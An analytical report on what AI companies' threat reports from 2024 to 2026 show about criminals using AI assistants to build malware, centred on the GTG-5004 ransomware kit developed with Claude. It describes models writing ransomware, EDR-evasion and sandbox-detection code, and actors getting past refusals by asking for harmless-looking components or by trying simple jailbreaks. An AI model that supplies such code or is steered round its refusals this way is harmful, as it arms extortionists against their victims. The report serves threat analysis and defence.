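# Criminal use of AI assistants to weaponize malicious code: what the threat reports of 2024 to 2026 show

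## What separates a demonstration from a weapon, and what counts as uplift?

Malware is software that damages, spies on or takes over a computer against its owner's wishes. Criminals have written and traded it for decades, and some now ask AI assistants to help write it. Most public knowledge of this comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they found and stopped, usually as case studies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing them in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), though that count includes scams and propaganda as well as malware. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published reports in March, August and November 2025, followed by *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September 2026. Google, the maker of Gemini, publishes a recurring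 series, and the latest edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), came out on 16 November.

A proof of concept is code written to show that an attack is possible, not to be used against real victims. Weaponization means making that code reliable, hidden and useful enough to deploy or sell. Security researchers regularly publish proofs of concept, so a model's ability to write one is weak evidence that it helps criminals. How much of the remaining work the model can take over, and for whom, matters more.

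### What a bare encryptor lacks

Ransomware illustrates the gap between a demonstration and a weapon. It is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that only someone with the right key can read them, and the attacker then demands payment for the key. Encryption is the easy part, because free libraries for it exist in every common programming language. A competent student could write a program in an afternoon that encrypts a folder, but nobody could make a living from that program.

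For ransomware to work, the victim must be unable to find the decryption key, and the criminal must be able to hand it over reliably after payment. MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact*, an entry in a standard catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes attackers who withhold a key for money from those who make data permanently inaccessible because they never saved or sent the key. Destructive software of this kind is called a wiper, and criminals sometimes produce one by mistake. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) analyzes ransomware that discards three of the four values needed to decrypt any file larger than 128 kilobytes, so nobody, including the attacker, can fully restore a database or a backup. Another ransomware program, Sicarii, has a related fault. According to Computer Weekly, it generates a new key pair each time it runs, encrypts with it, and then discards the private key,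 without which the files can't be decrypted. The ransomware researcher Cynthia Kaiser told victims not to pay, since they would get nothing useful back.

VolkLocker, from the hacktivist (politically motivated) group CyberVolk, has the opposite flaw. SentinelOne's *CyberVolk Returns* reports that VolkLocker encrypts all of a victim's files with a single master key stored in the program, and that it leaves a readable copy of this key in a temporary folder on the victim's machine, so a victim who finds the copy need not pay.

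Even with sound keys, the program has to avoid being stopped before it can run. Features that keep security software or analysts from recognising malware are called evasion. The main obstacle is EDR (endpoint detection and response) software, which monitors a computer's behaviour for signs of attack. Many criminals use a crypter, a tool that repackages malware so that scanners do not recognise it. Self-modifying malware also changes its own code after release, in some recent cases by querying a model. The criminal must also block recovery, because a victim with intact backups can ignore the demand, and must arrange to take payment without being traced by the police. An author who wants to sell the program also needs to provide a control panel and some support for customers, who may not be able to program.

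Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists the features of one such product. The seller is GTG-5004, Anthropic's label for a Britain-based actor it has observed abusing AI. The kit generated a key pair for each infection, had features to get past EDR, and deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps automatically. It came with a separate decryption tool and a web console for managing victims. It also had more routine features that a demonstration doesn't need. It handled errors to avoid crashing halfway through the encryption, adjusted its workload to the machine, and marked its victims to avoid infecting them twice.

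A criminal can skip much of this by not encrypting the victim's files. Data extortion means demanding payment for not publishing stolen data, with or without encryption. Without encryption there are no keys to mishandle, and the work shifts to breaking in and identifying which stolen files would harm the victim most if published.

### Five steps of evidence

A case study can establish quite different things about a piece of code, and they form a rough sequence:

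1. The actor asked a model for help.
2. The model produced code.
3. Someone saw the code outside the chat.
4. The actor sold or deployed it.
5. Victims came to harm.

Many cases document only the code. The opening case in OpenAI's full October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, concerns a Russian-speaking developer of tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer then asked for components that also have innocent uses, got them, and "likely assembled" them into malware elsewhere. OpenAI wrote "likely" because it could not verify anything that happened off its platform.

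Anthropic could trace another Russian-speaking developer's malware a little further. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that runs uploaded files past many antivirus scanners, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic took the uploads, which came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine, as a sign of possible deployment. They may be, but malware authors also upload their own work to see whether scanners detect it, so a sample on VirusTotal shows little more than that someone took the code out of the chat.

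GTG-5004 advertised the ransomware kit on criminal forums, which is evidence of an attempted sale but not that a buyer used the kit on anyone. The best-known early case of harm to victims is GTG-2002, an extortionist who used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks and steal data. Anthropic said 17 or more organisations were potentially affected within a month. Because the model ran commands inside the victims' networks rather than only writing code for later use, Anthropic's own records could contain traces of the attack itself.

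The steps may not be discovered in order. In May 2026, an earlier edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when attackers find or use it. Google had the code but no record of a conversation with an AI model, and did not believe that the criminals had used Gemini. Its analysts inferred that some AI model had helped because the code had a textbook style and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. There is no evidence that it caused harm, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the planned use.

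### What each company can see

An AI company mainly sees the requests and outputs on its own service, and it loses sight of most actors when they copy the code and leave. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model. If an actor gets one component from ChatGPT and another from Claude, each company sees only the component its own model produced. No AI company sees the requests or outputs of a model that the actor runs on private hardware.

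Google also learns about attacks through Mandiant, a firm it owns that organisations call in after a break-in. Mandiant's investigators can work backwards from the damage. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one Mandiant investigation of an intruder who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems. The intruder used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours, and stole thousands of them.

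All three companies choose what to publish, which limits what anyone can infer about the typical case. Anthropic's broadest survey covered 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) points out that even this survey left out accounts about which the company had too little detail.

### What counts as uplift

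Uplift is what an actor could do with the model beyond what the same actor could have done without it. This definition allows at least three different claims.

A model might supply a capability that nobody had before, such as a new way to defeat a whole class of security software. The companies describe very few such cases. Anthropic wrote that none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. The zero-day that Google found comes closest, because no manual could have explained an unpublished flaw. But it allowed a familiar kind of attack, in which someone who already had a valid password could bypass two-factor authentication.

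Professional ransomware authors have known for years how to do what GTG-5004's kit did. Anthropic judged that this particular seller could not have written the encryption or evasion features without Claude, which is a much weaker claim than saying the capability was new to everyone.

Or the actor may do the same work as before, only faster or against more targets. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". This is still harmful, because when an attack takes less effort, it becomes worthwhile to target victims who previously weren't worth the trouble, a point Anthropic makes about its own cases.

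Anthropic's 2026 definition covers all of these. The company describes uplift as the "capability boost" from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In one of its cases, an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, which illustrates speed. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, which illustrates scale. Depth is less clear, but seems to mean how far an actor can get into an unfamiliar system or a specialist subject. The definition awkwardly combines capability and harm, which are different quantities because someone can acquire a skill and never hurt anybody with it.

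OpenAI usually applies a narrower test, asking whether its models gave actors novel capabilities that they "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". It found no evidence of this in the Russian-speaking developer's case. It took a similar view of ScopeCreep, malware whose author had tried to speed up development with ChatGPT, and described the malware's capabilities as "not particularly novel". Nimmo and colleagues report the general finding that actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". Anthropic could agree and still count this as uplift, because speed is one of the things it measures.

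OpenAI's staff do not always apply the narrow test. In April 2026 Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, argued that even mid-tier models can give attackers "meaningful operational advantage" (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). Baker was making the case for giving defenders wider access to AI, and the advantage matters to that case whether or not it is novel.

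The two tests can give very different results on the same facts. Suppose Dale, who sells stolen streaming accounts and cannot program, spends three weeks asking a model for one component after another. A patient reader could have found each component in manuals, code repositories and published research. Dale ends up with working ransomware and uses it against ten small firms. Without the model, he would have given up in the first week. By OpenAI's test, the model provided no novel capability, because everything Dale received was already public. By Anthropic's test, it provided a great deal of uplift, because without it he would not have attacked any of the ten firms. OpenAI's test compares the model's help with what was already available, while Anthropic's compares what Dale did with what he could have done without the model.

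The two tests' results can also be reversed. Suppose the model gives Dale an evasion trick that appears in no public source, and the police arrest him before he uses it. The trick is a novel capability under OpenAI's test, even though there is no harm to count under Anthropic's, if that test is read as a measure of harm.

Neither test is easy to apply well. The phrase "could not otherwise have obtained" leaves out the time and skill needed to find scattered pieces, understand them and make them work together, which is a large part of weaponization. Anthropic met a version of this problem in June 2026, when it sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into MITRE's catalogue. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entry for using AI agents to run the whole attack, which was what set the most dangerous actors apart.

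Anthropic's test requires an estimate of what Dale would have done without the model, which nobody can observe. He might have given up, which would make the uplift ten firms. Or he might have bought a ready-made program (GTG-5004's cheapest cost $400) and hit eight firms with it, which would make the uplift two.

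## What did the first reports, from 2024 to early 2025, find?

In January 2024, before any AI company had published a threat report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* rated the expected uplift for attackers of three skill levels, from well-resourced states down to novices. The agency expected novices to gain a lot in phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. It was less worried about novices writing malware. Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI* quotes the agency's reasoning that malware development would still rely on human expertise in the near term, so any limited uplift would go to actors who were "already capable".

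The threat reports of the next fifteen months mostly fitted this forecast, but they were a poor test of it because until April 2025 nearly every hacker they described worked for a government or had links to one.

### Skilled groups with ordinary coding problems

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had blocked five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly wanted translations, background research and help with basic code. The Russian group, for instance, researched satellite communications and radar.

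Crimson Sandstorm, a group with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, came closer to weaponization, but OpenAI and Microsoft describe its activity differently. OpenAI wrote that the group researched common ways for malware to evade detection. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) says the group tried to get help with evasion code and to learn how to switch off antivirus software. The difference matters because security students also read about evasion, while asking for the code is a step towards a weapon. Neither company said whether the model supplied any code.

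OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4 with outside security experts and concluded that it offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what people could already do with public, non-AI tools. The company judged the five groups' activity to be consistent with those tests, but it had not measured what the groups gained. Microsoft said it had found no significant attacks using the models it was monitoring closely.

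How the companies found these groups limits what the verdict covers. Microsoft's analysts were already watching the infrastructure of known hacking groups and passed what they saw to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own service. Such a search finds only people whom someone is already tracking. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 50 ransomware groups, but it profiled only five, all state-linked.

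OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) describes three hacking cases, all linked to states or suspected to be, and each began with a tip from a source that OpenAI trusted. One concerns CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to the Revolutionary Guard that attacks the industrial controllers in water and power systems. Its attacks included one on a Pennsylvania water authority in November 2023 and one a month later that disrupted the water supply in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of certain industrial devices, help with scripts that searched for vulnerable equipment, and ways to disguise malicious code. OpenAI compared much of this to what an attacker would once have looked up in a search engine. It did not connect ChatGPT to either water attack, and the group's campaigns often require only a default password that nobody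 has changed.

SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, emailed malware to OpenAI's employees, but OpenAI reported no sign that ChatGPT had helped to write it. OpenAI learned of the emails in May 2024. The group had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem, and security filters blocked the emails. OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts that shared the group's infrastructure. Their users had asked about known vulnerabilities, debugged scripts and asked for attachment names that would get past filters.

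STORM-0817, an Iranian actor, used ChatGPT to help debug spyware it was writing for Android phones and to help develop the server that would receive the stolen data. Code fragments in its prompts indicated that the spyware could copy contacts, call logs, browsing history, files and screenshots, and report the phone's location. OpenAI called the spyware "relatively rudimentary", and it was still in development. The actor also debugged a simpler program, not itself malware, for collecting data from Instagram profiles, and apparently tried it out on an Iranian journalist who had criticised the government.

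Overall, OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in these actors' ability to create "substantially new malware". This is again a narrow test of novelty, and spyware can do harm without being new. OpenAI also said that actors mostly used its models at an intermediate stage, after they had acquired email accounts and other basics but before they released finished malware. If that is right, an AI company will mostly see unfinished code, including code that later works. STORM-0817's spyware was unfinished when OpenAI banned the accounts, but this is weak evidence about what became of it.

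OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes one case in which the company saw evidence from outside the chat. Users of accounts with possible links to North Korean state hackers debugged intrusion tools, including one for guessing the passwords of computers that allow remote access. While debugging, one user pasted in the web addresses of some compiled programs that security vendors did not yet seem to know about. OpenAI passed the addresses to a public scanning service, and several vendors now detect the programs. OpenAI's account does not indicate that ChatGPT helped to write them, and the company said that its models had either refused the users' requests or given them nothing novel. The users were also interested in cryptocurrency, probably to make money, so this case is closer to ordinary crime than the others.

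### What the models refused

Microsoft reported in February 2024 that Salmon Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, had asked for potentially malicious code and that the model had refused. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) has much more on refusals. Google looked at how hacking groups it already knew of had used Gemini. Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used it, and Iranian groups had used it most.

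A handful of actors tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google described these attempts as "low-effort", since the actors only rephrased a request and sent it again, or made small changes to public jailbreaks, such as adding a line asking for ransomware or other malware. Gemini refused the malware requests. One group asked for a program to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and gave up on the session when Gemini refused. A Chinese group failed to get help with taking apart a commercial endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. These refusals are decent evidence that Gemini could turn away casual attempts, but Google's data included no determined ones.

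Google reported that Gemini helped with simple coding tasks and refused elaborate or explicitly malicious ones. Some parts of malware are simple to code, however. A North Korean group wanted code that could detect whether it was running on a virtual machine, and Gemini supplied short snippets for simple checks of this kind. Analysts often open suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that is usually virtual, and malware that detects one can stay inactive to hide what it does. Legitimate software sometimes makes the same check, but in malware it is an evasion feature.

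Gemini's refusals also did not always depend on what the code would do. Gemini gave one group a program to convert text from one encoding to another, then refused when the group asked for the same thing in a different scripting language. A Russian group asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language and adding encryption to existing code. Both requests are directly relevant to weaponization, because a rewritten program may no longer match what scanners detect. Google did not say whether Gemini complied.

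Google found no sign of novel capabilities in any of this, and concluded that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume". It compared AI's use to skilled attackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits for security testers that criminals also use. For less skilled actors, it described AI as "a learning and productivity tool" that helped them develop tools more quickly. This may well be true, but the report's evidence comes almost entirely from government-backed groups. Its evidence on criminals was mainly advertisements from underground forums in 2023 and 2024 for chatbots such as WormGPT. The sellers promised help with malware and no restrictions, but the advertisements don't show that the chatbots could write working malware.

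### A novice with a malware builder

Anthropic published its March 2025 report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), on 23 April. One of the report's four case studies is about a person with limited coding skills who used Claude to develop two tools. The first was for doxing, which means finding and exposing someone's private details. It started with basic functions, probably taken from existing tools, and later gained facial recognition and dark web searches. The second produced malware to its user's specification. It started as a generator of simple scripts and became a program with a full graphical interface. The malware it produced was meant to get past security controls and maintain access to an infected computer.

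A graphical interface lets people use the builder even if they could not write or read the code it produces, which made this tool closer to a product than anything in the earlier reports. Anthropic did not say that the novice sold the tool or gave it to anyone, and it had "not confirmed real world deployment of this malware". It described the builder's output as "undetectable" but reported no test against security software, so the word is best read as the novice's aim.

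The table ranks the hacking cases from this period on the five steps of evidence. Only code or help from a model counts, so SweetSpecter does not rank higher for the malware it emailed, and the North Korean accounts do not rank higher for the programs they pointed to.

| Case | Reported | What the model contributed | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | February 2024 | Unclear for the evasion code | 1: asked for help |
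| Salmon Typhoon (China) | February 2024 | Refused the malicious code | 1: asked for help |
| CyberAv3ngers (Iran) | October 2024 | Debugging, research | 2: model produced code |
| SweetSpecter (China, suspected) | October 2024 | Research, some scripting help | 1, perhaps 2 |
| STORM-0817 (Iran) | October 2024 | Debugging of spyware, help with its server | 2: model produced code |
| Ransomware and malware requests to Gemini | January 2025 | Refused | 1: asked for help |
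| Sandbox checks (North Korea) | January 2025 | Short snippets | 2: model produced code |
| Intrusion tools (North Korea, possible) | February 2025 | Debugging, nothing novel | 2: model produced code |
| Novice's malware builder (no known state link) | April 2025 | Much of the development | 2: model produced code |

No malware known to have been developed with a model's help got past the second step. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group called the use of AI for technical support the "baseline" of 2024, and that description fits almost every row of the table.

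### Who can build malware

On these steps the novice ranks no higher than STORM-0817. The case matters because of who the person was.

OpenAI wrote that its models added little to what public tools already allowed, but it was describing groups that knew how to use those tools. CyberAv3ngers, for example, had been breaking into industrial controllers before OpenAI caught it on ChatGPT. A script from a model saves such a group some time, and "limited, incremental" is a fair description of the gain. The same script may be far more useful to someone like Dale, who cannot program. The conclusions of 2024 could therefore be right about every group they covered and still be wrong about beginners, because nobody had tested them on a beginner. The NCSC's forecast that uplift in malware would go only to the already capable was also untested.

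Searches that started from known groups were also unlikely to find beginners. Anthropic credits its discoveries to a method that starts from the conversations themselves. Software summarises large numbers of them so that investigators can spot patterns of misuse, and automated classifiers flag harmful requests. This can identify a person unknown to any government or security firm.

The case has one strength as evidence of uplift, because Anthropic could compare the same person's tools before and after. But beginners improve with practice anyway, and this novice seems to have started from ready-made code. Like Dale, the novice might have bought a ready-made tool instead. It is also a single case, and Anthropic does not explain how it judged the person's skill.

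Anthropic says that AI can "flatten the learning curve", which suggests that the novice was learning to program faster than they otherwise would have. But it also says that the tools were beyond the novice's skill level, which suggests that the novice was not learning much and that Claude was doing the work. The difference affects what a ban achieves, because someone who has learned to write malware can carry on without an account, while someone who depends on the model has to find another one or stop. The April 2025 report does not establish which was true of the novice. Four months later, Anthropic was much more definite about GTG-5004, who had a product on sale.

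## Could someone unable to write ransomware produce one to sell?

The seller GTG-5004 first advertised ransomware on 17 January 2025, then posted more advertisements, some with demonstration videos, on at least three criminal forums. The seller also ran a site on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, and described the products as "for educational and research use only" while advertising them to criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic concluded that the seller had used Claude to develop, market and distribute the ransomware, and apparently could not have made working malware without it.

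### What the money bought

The ransomware itself was the cheapest product, at $400. The full kit cost $800 and included a web console for managing victims and tools for controlling infected machines. The most expensive product, at $1,200, was a crypter for Windows 10 and 11 programs, which the seller called "FUD", forum slang for "fully undetectable".

The $400 program had to encrypt quickly, because a victim who notices in time can switch the machine off. It also had to keep the decryption key out of the victim's reach. A cipher that locks and unlocks with the same key is fast, but a readable copy of that key on the victim's machine lets the victim undo the attack, as with VolkLocker. Public-key encryption locks with a public key and unlocks with a private one, so a program can carry the public key without revealing the private one, but this method is far too slow for a whole disk. Ransomware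 authors therefore usually combine the two. The fast cipher encrypts the files, and the public key encrypts the fast cipher's key, so only someone who holds the private key can restore the files. Anthropic found both kinds of encryption in GTG-5004's program.

The program saved more time by working on several files at once and encrypting only the first 256 kilobytes of each. That makes most files unusable, but most of a large database would stay readable, and a specialist might recover some of it. The program also encrypted shared network folders, which in a small firm may hold everyone's work. It deleted Windows' own backup copies but could not delete backups kept on a disconnected drive.

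Several features were meant to help the ransomware evade detection. A program must send Windows a request for almost everything it does, and many EDR products monitor the functions that normally carry these requests. GTG-5004's program sent its requests without using those functions. It also disguised suspicious words in its code, checked for signs that an analyst was examining it, and could run inside a legitimate program. EDR can still react to other signs of ransomware, such as a program that rewrites thousands of files in a minute.

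Buyers of GTG-5004's full kit did not have to write their own console for managing victims. A criminal with several victims has to track who has paid and which key belongs to whom, and needs a server through which to deal with them. Sophos (2017), a security company, listed setting up such a server among the four main challenges of a ransomware campaign in its analysis of an older kit called Philadelphia.

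The crypter could also disguise other malware, so the seller could offer it to people with no interest in ransomware. It cost three times as much as the ransomware, which suggests the seller expected criminals to pay more for hiding malware than for the malware itself.

### How the kit developed

Anthropic divides the kit's development into three phases, which run roughly from a proof of concept to a weapon. The early versions had basic encryption and some evasion. The seller then added features to hinder analysts and to stop victims from recovering their files, and later added infrastructure for controlling the malware and more advanced ways of delivering it.

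Anthropic attributes the progress to "continued directional prompting", meaning that the seller kept telling Claude what to work on next. It does not explain whether the seller or Claude thought of the features. If the seller asked for each feature by name, they already knew a good deal about what ransomware needs, even without being able to write it. If the seller only asked for something better and Claude suggested the features, Claude supplied the design as well as the code, and so helped the seller much more.

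Anthropic doesn't date the phases either, so it is unclear how much of the kit existed when the seller posted the first advert in January.

### Did the seller depend on Claude?

Anthropic hedges this claim in most places, referring to the seller's "apparent dependency" on AI and saying that the seller "does not appear capable" of implementing encryption, anti-analysis features or low-level Windows techniques without Claude. But the same case study also describes actors "who cannot independently implement basic encryption", without a hedge. In its web summary, Anthropic credits the seller with "only basic coding skills". *FragBench* (2026), a paper on attacks that people hide in harmless-looking requests, describes the case as a move from "zero-skill" to ransomware vendor, though Anthropic never said that the seller had no skill.

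Asking an AI model for encryption code is poor evidence that someone can't write it, because competent programmers ask models for code they could write themselves. How someone troubleshoots is better evidence. When a program fails, people who understand it can usually say something useful about the fault, while people who don't may only be able to paste in the error message and ask for another version. Anthropic says the seller seemed unable to troubleshoot without AI, but it gives no examples. The same report includes simulated prompts to illustrate the ignorance of North Korean workers in fraudulent software engineering jobs, such as a question about how to check whether a programming language was installed. Its illustrations for GTG-5004 all show the seller's advertising.

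There is still some reason to trust Anthropic's judgement. Its analysts read the conversations, and they did not describe every malware author as unskilled. They wrote that the Russian-speaking developer whose samples appeared on VirusTotal had "strong Windows internals knowledge" and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. But that case also shows that an expert can rely heavily on a model, so the amount of code Claude wrote for GTG-5004 is not enough to establish what the seller could have done alone.

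### Did the product work, and did anyone buy it?

Anthropic lists the kit's features in enough detail to suggest that its analysts examined the code. It calls the ransomware "capable" and writes of tools that "can bypass EDR solutions", but it reports no test against any EDR product. A list of features is weak evidence that they work. VECT's developers also had ransomware to offer, and it destroyed large files because of a mistake that a feature list would not show. If Anthropic is right about the skills of the seller, GTG-5004, the seller was less able than most developers to catch such a mistake, because they could run the program but could not check it by reading the code.

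*‘Junk gun’ ransomware*, Sophos' study of cheap ransomware on criminal forums, explains that sellers often support a "fully undetectable" label with results from online scanners. These results almost always come from examining a file without running it, so they are a poor guide to what happens in a real attack.

Anthropic wrote in its web summary that the packages "were sold" to other criminals, but the evidence in the full report consists of adverts and videos, with no sales figures, buyers or named victims. Sophos found that the developer of another cheap product, Kryptina, struggled to find customers and eventually gave it away. The developer of a rival called Nevermore reported earning "more than I expected".

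Anthropic banned the seller's account, alerted its partners and introduced new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. Its report included the seller's website and email address, which gave other investigators leads. Even so, no security firm appears to have published an analysis of the samples, and no police force appears to have announced an arrest.

A similar case in Japan did reach a court. The Japan Times (2024) reported the arrest of Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki who told police that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI. Police suspected him of getting designs for malicious programs from free AI tools and combining them. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that the Tokyo District Court convicted him of using generative AI to create a computer virus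 that resembled ransomware, and gave him a suspended three-year sentence. He had made it at home around 31 March 2023, almost two years before GTG-5004's first advert. The conviction is firmer evidence than a threat report that someone used AI to make such code. But the offence was creating the virus, so the conviction doesn't show that it was good enough to sell.

### What a seller could get without AI

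William Lyne, head of economic and cybercrime at London's Metropolitan Police, says a market in criminal products and services has made it far easier to become a cybercriminal. Lyne said in ITPro's *Ransomware cartels are fragmenting into volatile splinter groups* (2026) that the people in this market are "generally not innovative" and change their methods only when they are earning less or see a chance to earn more.

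This market has long included ransomware for people who can't program. Krebs on Security (2017) described the Philadelphia kit as one of the point-and-click tools that made it "stupid simple" to start extorting people. It cost about $400, the same as GTG-5004's cheapest product eight years later. Sophos (2017), which analysed the kit, said its makers ran their business like a legitimate software company. They had a professional-looking introductory video on YouTube.

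Later, criminals could get better ransomware for free. In September 2021, someone leaked the source code of Babuk, a ransomware program used against hospitals and governments. A year later, the builder for LockBit 3.0 leaked too. A builder lets the user pick settings from a menu and get finished ransomware without writing or seeing the code. Cisco Talos, a security research group, warned in 2023 that these leaks let novices make their own variants with little effort. Trend Micro's *LockBit attempts to stay afloat with a new version* concludes that the LockBit leak made it easier for criminals to start their own ransomware services.

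People did use the leaked builder. Kaspersky's researchers examined 396 samples of LockBit 3.0 for Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*, and found that many of the settings were the builder's defaults. They suggested the users were in a hurry or lazy. In 77 samples the ransom note did not mention LockBit, so outsiders probably made them. Soon after the leak, Kaspersky also investigated a break-in where the attacker had encrypted critical systems with a LockBit variant and signed the ransom note "National Hazard Agency", a previously unknown name.

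The closest comparison with GTG-5004 is the cheap ransomware that Sophos found on four forums between June 2023 and February 2024. Some of the 19 varieties were free or unfinished, and most of those on sale had a one-off price. In ransomware-as-a-service, by contrast, a developer typically supplies the program to other criminals, called affiliates, and takes a share of the ransoms. Anthropic calls GTG-5004's business ransomware-as-a-service, but it reports flat prices and no share of the ransoms, so the business looks more like the ones Sophos studied.

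Judging by listed features, GTG-5004's program was better than most of these. Six of the 19 adverts mentioned encrypting several files at once, three mentioned deleting Windows' backup copies, and only two mentioned any defence against analysts. GTG-5004's program had all three. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Sophos relied on what sellers chose to advertise, while Anthropic could list features from its own analysis.

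Anyone could also buy a service that hid malware. Unit 42's *Crypted Hearts* describes HeartCrypt, a service that repackaged customers' malware for $20 a file. In its first eight months, criminals used it on more than 2,000 malicious programs from about 45 malware families. In May 2025 American and Dutch authorities, working with Finnish police, seized four sites that criminals had used for more than a decade to disguise malware or test it against antivirus software. Such services cost between $15 and $1,000, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*.

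| Product or service | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia ransomware kit | 2017 | About $400 |
| LockBit 3.0 builder | Leaked September 2022 | Free |
| Cheap ransomware in Sophos' study | June 2023 to February 2024 | Median $375 |
| HeartCrypt repackaging service | From February 2024 | $20 a file |
| GTG-5004's ransomware | 2025 | $400 |
| GTG-5004's full kit | 2025 | $800 |
| GTG-5004's crypter | 2025 | $1,200 |

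GTG-5004's crypter cost as much as having HeartCrypt repackage 60 files. It would be cheaper for a criminal with more files than that, as long as it kept working.

Some of the sellers in Sophos' study may have used AI, since ChatGPT was already available. But the Philadelphia ransomware and the leaks of Babuk and LockBit 3.0 predate ChatGPT, so a criminal did not need a chatbot to obtain working ransomware.

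### A familiar product from an unlikely maker

GTG-5004 changed little for buyers, because even someone like Dale could have bought something similar elsewhere or used a leaked builder for free. Almost nothing here would pass OpenAI's test of novelty. Anthropic calls the malware "novel", but this can only mean that the code was newly written, because the methods Anthropic lists were already known.

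The seller's own gain from Claude is harder to dismiss. A leaked builder gives someone ransomware to use, but it is harder to charge $400 for something anyone can download. Still, one seller in Sophos' study asked $500 for Yasmha, openly described as a variant of Yashma, which Cisco Talos traces to a leaked builder called Chaos. GTG-5004 could have tried the same thing without Claude's help.

New code may get past security software more often than this kind of copy, because scanners have no record of it. Multiple security products already detected Yasmha, and Cisco Talos points out that defenders can study leaked source code and write rules to recognise programs built from it. If GTG-5004's ransomware did evade detection more often than a rebranded leak, Claude gave the seller something that the free alternatives could not, but nobody can tell whether it did without testing the samples.

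Even crude ransomware can do harm when the victims have little protection. Sophos found one forum user who claimed to be targeting "5-6 companies with no IT security at all". The company confirmed attacks with only one of the 19 varieties, Evil Extractor, and found unverified claims of attacks with three others. *Cheap independently produced junk gun ransomware infiltrates dark web* (Sophos, 2024) is less precise and counts all four as used in attacks. Small victims rarely attract publicity, so the real number could be higher.

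Writing the program is also only one of a beginner's problems. Sophos found people who had broken into a network but did not know how to deploy ransomware there, and others who had working malware but did not know how to price or sell it. Even with leaked professional code, the criminals Cisco Talos studied demanded ransoms of between $3.50 and $4,390, while well-known gangs typically demanded millions. GTG-5004 did have prices, videos and a website. Anthropic says that Claude helped with the marketing, but it does not describe how.

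GTG-5004 is a single case and does not show how many other people could do the same. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime. Unskilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and most of those who did benefit could already program. The paper also questions the reliability of case studies from security companies, which have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

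By September 2026 Anthropic had reached nearly the opposite view, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The views differ partly because they are based on different groups. Anthropic's newer cases are mostly about people who use AI to carry out attacks, and it selected them because they were notable. Hughes and colleagues were looking for what is common among ordinary forum users, and on that question their evidence is much better than a single seller's story. But it could miss sellers who depend on AI, since they have little reason to tell customers that an AI wrote the malware and that they can't fix it. Anthropic could see this in GTG-5004's conversations, whereas a researcher reading the adverts might not.

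Hughes and colleagues describe a future, which they call "vibercrime", in which sellers like GTG-5004 become common. In this scenario, AI brings more unskilled people into the market, and they offer low-quality products built on "fragile codebases that their maintainers do not understand". Such a seller would have trouble keeping customers, because a crypter needs regular changes as scanners are updated to detect its output, and buyers want help when something breaks. Anthropic's ban may have interrupted GTG-5004's updates and support, but it did not affect copies that buyers already had.

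## What did models contribute to extortion?

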